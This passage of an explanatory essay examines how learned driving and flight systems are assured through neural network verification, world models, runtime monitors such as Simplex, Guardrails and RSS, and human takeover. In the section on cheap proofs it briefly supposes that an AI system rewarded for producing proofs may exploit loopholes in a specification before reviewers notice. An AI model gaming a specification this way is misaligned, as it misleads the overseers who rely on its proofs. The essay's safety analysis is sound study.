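For cars, Nolte and colleagues have the stronger case, because the lack of a complete list of road situations is a bigger obstacle than the difficulty of understanding the network. Even if engineers could fully understand a network's reasoning, they would still not know which situations they had failed to plan for. But if they had a complete list of situations, the frequency of each, and a simulator that reproduced them accurately, they could estimate a car's crash rate by testing it, without understanding its network.

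Testing cannot confirm the failure-rate targets for the most critical aircraft systems, so assessors depend on being able to inspect the design. Losing that ability is therefore a bigger problem for these systems than for road vehicles.

Carmakers would gain little by going back to hand-written rules, because those rules couldn't cover the variety of people on a street. Systems that work in an open context therefore tend to need machine learning, and engineers have to deal with the problems of both.

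ISO/PAS 8800, the guidance on AI in cars that ISO published in 2024, deals mainly with what is specific to machine learning. It adds steps for setting data requirements, analysing the model's errors and monitoring its performance throughout the car's life. It assumes that the carmaker has already analysed the hazards of the whole car and written safety requirements for it. It requires a traceable link between those requirements and the ones for the model but, as Nolte and colleagues point out, provides no specific method for making that link.

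The missing method matters because a model's score can mean very different things for the car. Suppose a camera takes 30 images a second and the network misses the pedestrian in 1% of them. If the misses are independent of each other, the chance of missing the same person for a full second is

0.01³⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰,

which is as good as never. But if the 1% consists of people in unusual clothing whom the network never recognises, one pedestrian in a hundred will be invisible to the car for as long as they are in front of it. Both networks score 99%.

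## Can a neural network be proved safe?

Testing checks a network only on the inputs that someone tried, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, an engineer might require that it advise a turn whenever another aircraft is close and straight ahead. A proof would establish that the network does so in every such encounter. If it doesn't, a thorough enough search will find a counterexample, a specific encounter in which the network gives the wrong advice.

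Verifying a neural network doesn't require anyone to understand it, because a computer can work through the network's arithmetic without any information about what the calculations are for.

### Searching cases and calculating bounds

Most networks that researchers have verified consist largely of neurons that compute ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is active when x is positive and inactive otherwise. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, every output is a linear formula of the inputs. Linear programming, a standard method, can then quickly determine whether any input that fits the pattern leads to an unacceptable output. An exact search covers all the patterns in this way, and if it finds no such input, the proof is complete.

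A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, patterns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The paper's program, also called Reluplex, skips most of the patterns because neurons constrain one another. After it tried both settings for about 10% of the neurons, the others often had only one possible setting.

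Bound propagation is much faster but less precise. A program takes the range of each input, calculates the range of each neuron in the first layer, uses those to calculate the ranges in the next, and continues to the output. If the final range is acceptable, one pass through the network proves the claim. If it isn't, the claim may still be true, because the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones.

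Suppose that a network's input x lies between 0 and 1, that two neurons both compute ReLU(x), and that the network outputs the difference between them. The output is always 0. But a program that tracks only the range of each neuron doesn't record that the two are always equal. It treats one as possibly 0 while the other is 1, so it calculates an output range from −1 to 1. If the requirement is that the output never exceeds 0.1, the network meets it, but the program can't prove that it does.

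One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces. With x between 0 and 0.5, the calculated range shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5, and with ten pieces it is narrow enough to prove the requirement. Ten pieces for each of five inputs make 100,000 combinations, which is manageable. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, far too many to cut up every range.

Better programs keep a formula for each neuron as well as a range. Here both formulas are x, and x − x = 0. A neuron whose input could be positive or negative has no single linear formula, so the program encloses it between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, for example, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2. That line allows a value of 0.5 at x = 0, where the true value is 0, and such errors build up from layer to layer. When they get too big, the program picks a neuron, treats its active and inactive cases separately,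 and calculates the bounds again. The best current tools combine bounds and case-splitting in this way, a method called branch and bound.

### Collision avoidance for drones

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers had calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

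The prototype that Katz and colleagues examined has 45 networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction the intruder is in, the direction it is heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

Developers had already tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but encounters between the tested ones could still produce bad advice. Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, including these:

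| Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
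| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The last counterexample exposed a real fault, since the network's output for that input did not match the table. Signs of the fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

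The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be harmless. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so if an aircraft was already turning, they could rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder was far away. The developers decided this was acceptable. Specialists had therefore written a requirement that the system did not need to meet, even though the problem had only five inputs.

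The requirements could be precise because the inputs are physical quantities, so "close and directly ahead" can be defined as a range of distances and a range of angles. The table also supplied the right answers, much as an older algorithm did for the cruise-altitude adviser.

These proofs concern only the networks. They don't show that the sensors measure the distance correctly, or that an aircraft following the advice will miss the other one. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but acknowledged that this did not strictly guarantee correct results.

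### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 tasks, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving that the network met the requirement in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

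In 2017 Reluplex needed about ten days of computing for the ACAS Xu requirements that it settled, and one of them alone took two days. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of about two minutes each. The table shows the winner's results on some of the task sets:

| Task set | Adjustable numbers per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
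| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Photographs, one large network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Nearly a third of the tasks involve the tiny sentence networks, and without them the winner's overall share falls from 94% to 91%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many real networks researchers could verify, because of how the tasks were chosen. A task set got into the main track if at least half the teams voted for it, and the people who built some of the sets had filtered out the easy cases.

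How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The largest network had 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 of its requirements, but some of those allowed only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons fixed as either active or inactive. The transformers in the competition were about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify. Transformers, the design behind language models and many newer driving systems, multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Fixing which neurons are active doesn't make the resulting formula linear, so the bounds stay loose. The competition's transformers were also cut-down versions with two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

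No tool proved any of the traffic-sign networks safe. The best of these networks recognised 96% of German signs in ordinary tests, yet the winning tool found an image that misled the network in 36 of the 45 tasks. Finding these failures is useful, since testing alone might have missed them, but a carmaker could not base a safety argument on the results.

Verification tools make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect, and one from the winner. The tenth-placed tool reported that it had proved all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner. That is hard to believe but also hard to refute, because the organisers can reject a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The creators of this task set had also removed the cases where counterexamples were easy to find. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually supply proofs that a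 separate program can check.

### What can anyone write about pixels?

Most of the image tasks check robustness to small changes. Given a photograph that the network classifies correctly, the network must give the same answer if every pixel value changes by no more than a small amount. This requirement is easy to write mathematically because it only limits each pixel value to a range.

It covers an enormous number of images, but they all look alike. In the transformer tasks, each of the 3,072 numbers in an image could go up or down by one step out of 255. Counting only whole steps, that allows about

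3³⁰⁷² ≈ 10¹⁴⁶⁶

images. To a person they are all the same picture. If the pedestrian in it takes one step to the left, the new picture is outside the set and the proof doesn't apply.

The winner proved 93 of the 100 requirements in another of the competition's tasks, which deals with tiny camera movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Camera movement sounds closer to what a car needs, but a car driving at 30 miles per hour with a camera that takes 30 images a second moves about 45,000 times that distance between one image and the next.

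Carmakers want something closer to "Always detect pedestrians", an example used in *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025). The paper points out that the network receives only raw pixels, and nothing in the requirement refers to pixels.

More effort may not close this gap. If someone could write down exactly which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian, that definition would be a pedestrian detector, and carmakers would have much less need to train one. Galois, an American company specialising in mathematical proofs about software, notes that machine learning works best in the areas where people lack a good definition.

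Engineers can still state partial requirements. Collins Aerospace gave the competition three networks that estimate how much life an aircraft component has left. Nobody can specify the right estimate for every set of sensor readings, but the estimate should change in a consistent direction when certain readings rise, and should stay within an expected range for certain inputs. Seven tools settled all 62 of these tasks. Such proofs are useful because they rule out some absurd behaviour, but a network can meet all these requirements and still give wrong estimates.

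A second approach uses another network to supply the missing definition. In one task set, a generator network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The requirement that the two distances nearly match is easy to write down. The winner settled 20 of the 21 tasks, finding counterexamples in 12. But a proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can draw, which may not include a lorry lying on its side.

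Mavridou and colleagues propose using a model trained on images and captions to judge whether a scene contains an object such as a traffic cone. In their example, the cone counts as present if the model's similarity score for the image and the caption is above 0.4. This makes the requirement checkable, but the definition of "cone" then depends on a second unproved network.

### Adding a model of the world

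Even a perfect statement about pixels would describe only what the network outputs, while people on the street care about whether the car hits them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes proofs about outcomes. Its 17 authors include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They are mainly concerned with AI far more powerful than a driving system, but they intend the method for safety-critical systems generally and use cars as one example.

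A "guaranteed safe" system would have three parts besides the AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least gives a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

For a car, the world model would include how hard the brakes work on wet asphalt and how fast people can move. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody can predict people's behaviour accurately, and suggest defining a range of possible behaviour and proving the system safe for all of it.

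It is difficult to choose how wide to make that range. Suppose the model allows a person standing one metre from the car's path to step out at 2 metres per second. The car then has half a second's warning. If it brakes at 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity with no delay, it can stop in time only if its speed v and deceleration a satisfy v/2a ≤ 0.5 seconds, so it must pass that person at no more than about 20 miles per hour. On a busy street with a 30-mile-per-hour limit, it would never reach the limit. If the engineers assume instead that people on the kerb stay there, the car can drive normally, but the guarantee does not cover anyone who steps out.

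The approach has one large advantage over test driving. Old test miles become less useful when the software changes. With a proof, engineers could rerun it for each new version and keep the evidence for the world model, since new software doesn't change how people walk or how tyres grip.

### Objections and replies

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing tool, argues that even a small language model has a few billion adjustable numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. The competition results support this. The speaker also argues that using a world model doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. The speaker would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

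Andrew Dickson makes a related argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even if they did, a system could hardly collect accurate enough data about its surroundings to derive strong guarantees.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model, and gave three replies. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a probability ε of being wrong in each time step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

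(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the world model has a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerously wrong in any hour, for example, the guarantee of safety over a thousand hours is 99.9%. This reasoning is sound, but it has the same problem as test driving. To support aviation's strictest target, the world model could be dangerously wrong no more than once in a billion hours, which nobody could confirm by observation alone. Engineers can make the task easier by testing some parts of the model separately, such as the brakes, but they can't do that with surprises nobody has thought to include.

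Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must understand the world well, so accurate world models must be possible by the time one exists. That may be true of the very powerful systems they worry about most, but the argument doesn't apply to a self-driving car, which can kill someone because it understands the street badly.

The third reply is the best. Every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing where others can examine them. Test driving, for example, assumes that next year's roads will resemble last year's, and people often leave that unstated. The reply justifies writing a world model, but not much confidence in the resulting number.

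Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, also argued in the discussion under Dickson's essay that engineers don't have to verify whatever system they are given, because they can design systems so that verification is possible. He pointed out that branches of engineering already have formal models and design rules. Designing for verification works well for brakes and software, and a carmaker can do it for its car, but it has no such control over the street.

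Another participant in that discussion said the limit might lie in the specification. A program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions at once, but to prove that it will cause no harm anywhere else, the specification would have to include every way the rest of the world could go wrong. Testers face the same difficulty when they try to complete a catalogue of driving scenarios.

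### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple got the chance to try the idea at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The programme, described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, has £59 million, began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. At first it aimed to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in real physical systems, such as electricity grids.

ARIA had intended to fund a dedicated team to train AI for this kind of work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought ordinary models would soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA cancelled the competition to choose the team shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. It later also dropped a planned call for projects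 on physical systems.

Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now an adviser. The revised plan she set out in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects, with a total of £22 million, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

ARIA's stated reasons for moving from physical projects to software are the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and both are plausible. It didn't drop the physical projects for failing, and it let those already under way finish, including one on the supply of medicines. But software is also where this method has the fewest problems, because the world model for a program can be an exact description of the computer it runs on and doesn't have to predict how pedestrians behave. The programme's main demonstrations will therefore provide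 little evidence about whether anyone can give a useful guarantee for a robotaxi.

### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was a major obstacle to verifying even ordinary software, but AI is removing it. A model writes a program together with a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, well-tested program called a kernel checks every step. Nobody has to trust the model, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof, whoever wrote it. In 2024 Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate by 2026, a forecast that was too cautious.

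Researchers also use AI to build verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months by having Anthropic's Claude write the code. Vibecheck settled 3,108 tasks, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers found no incorrect answers from it.

Some proofs about networks should become easier too. An engineer can show that a drone's controller is stable by finding a function that assigns a number to every state of the drone. The number must keep decreasing until the drone is steady, as a ball in a bowl loses height until it rests at the bottom. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check, so AI can do the search. The competition included 80 tasks of this kind for a simplified drone, and the two best tools settled all of them.

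A more ambitious idea is to replace the network with a program that can be proved correct. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by a supporter of the approach, describes software that examined a network trained to add numbers, extracted its method as a readable program, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. Addition has a short, exact definition against which the program could be checked. A program extracted from a pedestrian-detection network might be easier to read than the network, but nobody could define correctness for it.

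Making proofs easier to produce therefore leaves the hardest part of the work to people. Ammann writes that as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people need to examine those carefully. A kernel will accept a valid proof of a useless statement. Suppose the requirement is "whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, the car brakes in time". A car whose detector never reports a pedestrian meets this requirement. If developers reward an AI system for producing proofs, it may well find such loopholes before a reviewer does.

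AI can also help with specifications. In the system that Mavridou and colleagues propose, a language model turns an English requirement into several precise versions, one for each way of reading it. The software shows the engineer concrete situations in which the versions give different results, and the engineer accepts or rejects each situation. That should catch ambiguous wording, and it might have caught the unnecessary ACAS Xu requirement. It is less likely to help when nobody thought of a requirement, such as slowing down for people hidden between parked vans.

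For a driverless car, proofs that take little work to produce will probably be most useful for the ordinary software around the network, where engineers can write exact requirements. This software includes any simple component that can override the network when it makes a mistake.

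## Can a simpler system guard a learned one?

Engineers who cannot prove that a network always acts safely may still be able to limit the harm it does. They can put a separate, simpler component called a runtime monitor between the network and the brakes or flight controls. The monitor checks the network's next action and overrides it when a safety condition is about to fail.

The strictest proof then has to cover only the monitor and whatever takes over from the network. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that such a proof doesn't depend on how the network works, so engineers need not repeat it each time they retrain the network. Test miles, by contrast, would have to be driven again after retraining.

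A guard is also easier to specify than a good driver. Nenchev (2024), an engineer at BMW, writes in *Challenges and remedies for developing safe automated driving functions* that comfortable driving is very hard to describe formally. Engineers have therefore mostly used controllers generated from formal requirements as safety limiters or monitors for other controllers.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

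The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller (which can be a neural network), a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switch that selects between them. The Boeing 777 similarly pairs sophisticated normal flight-control software with a simpler secondary controller, though neither uses learning.

The hard part is deciding when to switch to the backup. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The switch must therefore happen while the backup can still prevent the crash.

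Suppose a car is heading for a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, and the backup can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Braking takes

20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

If the monitor checks the situation every 0.1 seconds and the brakes need another 0.4 seconds to reach full force, the car covers a further 10 metres before braking fully, so the switch must act at least 35 metres from the lorry. If it waits until 30 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 20 miles per hour.

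On a wet road that halves the braking force, the switch must act at 60 metres. A monitor set for a dry road would then act too late, and the car would hit the lorry at about 32 miles per hour. If the monitor were always set for a wet road, it would often interrupt the network unnecessarily on dry days. So even this simple guard needs information about how slippery the road is.

Later designs relax some of the original conditions. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, say that in the traditional version the backup keeps control for good once the switch has acted. In a taxi, one alarm would then end normal driving for the day. Their version can return control to the network and also retrains the network while the system is running. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the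 need to verify the backup in advance. Their software checks the backup's commands while the system is running, so the backup can be a neural network too. In one case study, the system provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s even though its networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

### Guards in flight

The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an automatic guard against hitting the ground in 2014. In May 2016, as Hobbs and colleagues recount, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The guard rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

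A newer guard, called Guardrails, blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre so that control doesn't change hands abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it works. The software predicts what would happen if the backup took over now, and finds the smallest safety margin h that the aircraft would have along the way. The command it sends is then

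(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh).

When the margin is large, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how late the guard steps in.

In September 2024, test pilots flew Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, and deliberately tried to break its limits by climbing above 22,700 feet, descending below 18,700, crossing a boundary in the air and pulling more than 4 g. Guardrails passed all 14 test scenarios over five flights. It held the altitude and boundary limits, but the measured force exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g because the controls respond in a more complicated way than the guard's model assumes. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near an altitude limit when the pilot kept pushing against it.

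Fourteen successes in a row would, on their own, show only that the guard fails in fewer than about one in five such scenarios. The mathematical argument is stronger evidence. The flights mainly tested whether the argument's simplified model of the aircraft, which represents it as a single point and leaves out wind, was good enough.

Guardrails supervised a human pilot in these tests. AI had already been flying the same aircraft since December 2022, and in September 2023 it flew against a crewed F-16, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Safety pilots guarded those flights and could disengage the AI, but Edwards Air Force Base reports that they never had to.

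Collins Aerospace has tried an automatic guard on a learned system. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration with a Boeing neural network that plans how to avoid other aircraft. The guard predicted where each plan would lead, then selected either the network's plan or a backup planner's. The engineers also tested the guard with an intentionally defective network, though Cofer gave no success rate. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes an earlier demonstration, in which a guard kept an aircraft safe on the ground despite defects in the network steering it.

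### A safe distance for cars

Mobileye proposed a guard for road traffic in 2017. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out, turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
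5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, they imagine the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as it is assumed able to. The car behind speeds up for a short response time ρ before it starts braking. If the rear car is travelling at v_r and the front car at v_f, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

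or zero if the result is negative. Here a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during the response time, b is the braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the car in front. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before braking and the third gives its braking distance. The last subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

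The table uses two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour, with a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

| Assumed braking, in metres per second squared | Minimum distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car 6, front car at most 8 | 39 metres | 1.3 seconds |
| Rear car 6, front car at most 10 | 50 metres | 1.7 seconds |
| Rear car 6, front car can stop instantly | 95 metres | 3.2 seconds |
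| Rear car only 3, front car at most 8 | 119 metres | 4.0 seconds |

If the assumptions hold and the rear car responds as required whenever the gap gets too short, it will never hit the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, and show that there would be no collisions if all road users followed the rules.

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than B. A developer can choose a very large B, but then the car leaves such a long gap that other drivers will keep moving into it. Slopes and ice make the choice harder. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that a single worst-case distance for every road would probably produce a car that nobody wants to use. It suggests dividing the operational design domain into small sets of conditions and proving safety in each. That is sensible, but the car must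 then recognise which set of conditions it is in.

A second limitation is that RSS is designed to stop the car from causing accidents, which is a weaker aim than preventing harm. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and the car has a green one. RSS allows the car to drive past at normal speed, on the assumption that the person will stay on the pavement. If the person steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. Any usable model of pedestrians needs an assumption like this, but a car could follow RSS perfectly and still kill people whom a more cautious driver would not have hit.

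### When the guard cannot see the hazard

The following-distance formula also assumes that the car has detected whatever is ahead. An F-16 can get its altitude from instruments, but a car has to find pedestrians in its sensor data, usually with a trained network. If the guard and the planner get their list of objects from the same network, neither can respond to a person the network misses. The guard will wrongly calculate that the road is clear, even though its proof is mathematically correct.

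Bad position data can defeat a guard, as Zongo and Wei (2026) show with simulated delivery drones in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. A network had learned to keep the drones apart by making each one slow down, hold its speed or speed up. Zongo and Wei corrupted the satellite positions by up to 60 metres, choosing the errors that best hid the danger. They then compared two remedies, both of which first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the corrupted data. One used a hand-written safety rule to override the network's commands, and it barely helped. The other gave the network the worst-case positions and followed its commands, which cut near mid-air collisions by 90%.

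A likely reason is that the hand-written rule looked only one second ahead, while the network had learned from millions of simulated interactions to react early. A different rule might have done better. But the successful remedy loses the main advantage of a guard, because safety again depends on a network that nobody has proved safe.

The usual answer to a blind spot is a second channel with different sensors and software. Suppose each channel misses a hazard once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both miss the same hazard in

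1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million demands.

If instead a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects both, the chance is about

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000,

a hundred times worse. A third channel with the same weakness would hardly change that figure. Engineers would do better to find and remove the shared cause.

Mobileye's argument for its sensing depends on such causes being very rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each makes a given type of mistake with probability p per hour, they calculate that the vote misses a danger or reports a false one with a probability of at most

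6cp²,

where c is 1 if the failures are independent and larger if they tend to happen together. With c = 1, a target of one mistake in a billion hours requires each subsystem to fail no more than about once in 77,000 hours. A developer could check that with recorded driving on the order of 100,000 hours, instead of a billion.

But if a tenth of those failures are shared, two subsystems will miss the same danger about once in 770,000 hours, which is 1,300 times the target rate. Testing each subsystem separately cannot rule out such shared failures. To confirm that joint failures meet the target rate, the developer would again need about a billion hours of driving. The argument therefore replaces most of the testing with an assumption that the subsystems fail independently.

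Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons for the assumption. Bad weather affects cameras but has little effect on radar, while metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in it, while lidar may detect objects that aren't there. These differences are good reasons to expect fewer shared failures, but much weaker support for the claim that almost none remain, especially if developers train the networks for all three sensors on drives through the same cities. A gap in that data, such as the absence of people in unusual costumes, could affect all three.

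Evidence from other software also suggests caution about assuming that separate systems fail independently. Knight and Leveson's hand-written programs tended to fail together, and trained models can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This doesn't measure how often a camera and a radar miss the same pedestrian, and robotaxi developers don't seem to have published that figure.

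### Recognising the unfamiliar

A guard could also step in whenever the network receives an input unlike its training data. The National Academies recommend giving each learned component its own novelty detector, but they explain that such detectors miss some novel inputs because a network learns only the features it needs for its task. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a feature the network hasn't learned, the network may represent them all in the same way, and the detector won't flag the new object.

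In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained models to estimate how typical an image was of the training set. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as more typical than the photographs of animals and vehicles. Researchers have since developed better detectors of unfamiliar images, but the result shows that a method that looks reasonable can fail on images people easily tell apart.

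Developers also struggle to collect test cases of unfamiliar objects. The National Academies note that once engineers have examples of such an object, they usually want to train the network on them, which makes the object familiar to the network.

False alarms limit how sensitive a detector can be. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If the detector wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will raise about 11 false alarms an hour, far too many for the car to make an emergency stop each time. The National Academies suggest a milder response. If a car cannot identify something 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and get a better look as it approaches. A false alarm then does little harm, but this response doesn't help when the detector wrongly treats an object as familiar.

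### Where stopping is safe

A guard also needs a safe state into which it can bring the machine. The table compares three cases, assuming that the robot brakes at 2 m/s² and the car brakes gently, at 3 m/s².

| Machine | Reaching a safe state | What must keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot at 2 metres per second | Stop within 1 metre | Brakes |
| Car on a freeway at 30 metres per second | Slow down over 10 seconds and 150 metres, preferably onto the shoulder | Brakes, steering and enough sensing to change lanes |
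| Airliner over an ocean | Fly to an airport that may be hours away | Nearly everything needed to fly and land |

The warehouse robot is the easiest to guard, because a needless stop usually only causes a delay. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, so it should pull over, but to do that it must detect traffic in the next lane just after its sensing or planning has gone wrong. Pulling over can also cause harm, as it did in October 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian and then tried to pull over with her underneath.

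An aircraft's backup must itself be a capable controller. The guards on the F-16s could be simple partly because they only had to prevent an immediate danger, and a pilot could then resume flying. An aircraft with no pilot would also need a backup that could land it.

### People as guards

Many systems rely on a person to take over. This works best when the person is alert and has little else to do, like the safety pilots on the X-62A, and badly when the person has watched a reliable machine for months. If a driver has to take over once in every 100,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year will do so about once in eight years. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a dial for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour. Uber's employee in Tempe was also supposed to be watching the road, but had looked away before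 the crash.

Even a person who responds to an alarm needs time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. A car at 30 metres per second travels 81 metres in that time. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, and drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or another device. A driver who has touched the wheel or brake may not yet have understood the situation.

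A human driver is a poor guard when a pedestrian steps into the road, but can be a reasonable one when the car can give plenty of warning, for instance before it leaves its operational design domain. UN Regulation 157 normally requires a car to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it starts to stop by itself, and the car still has to drive safely during that time.

Remote staff are even less likely to prevent a sudden crash, because they first have to receive the images and work out what is happening. They are more useful once the car has slowed or stopped and can wait for advice. But the car usually has to request help, and if its network has misread a scene with high confidence, the network's output won't indicate that help is needed.

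Remote help can also fail for many cars at once, as it did during San Francisco's power cut. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs one minute of help every four hours. On average, about four cars need help at any moment, which a small team can handle. If a power cut means each car needs a minute of help every five minutes, the average rises to 200. The company must either keep enough staff for such a day or build cars that can manage without remote help.

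## How do companies argue that a driverless car is ready, and has the record borne them out?

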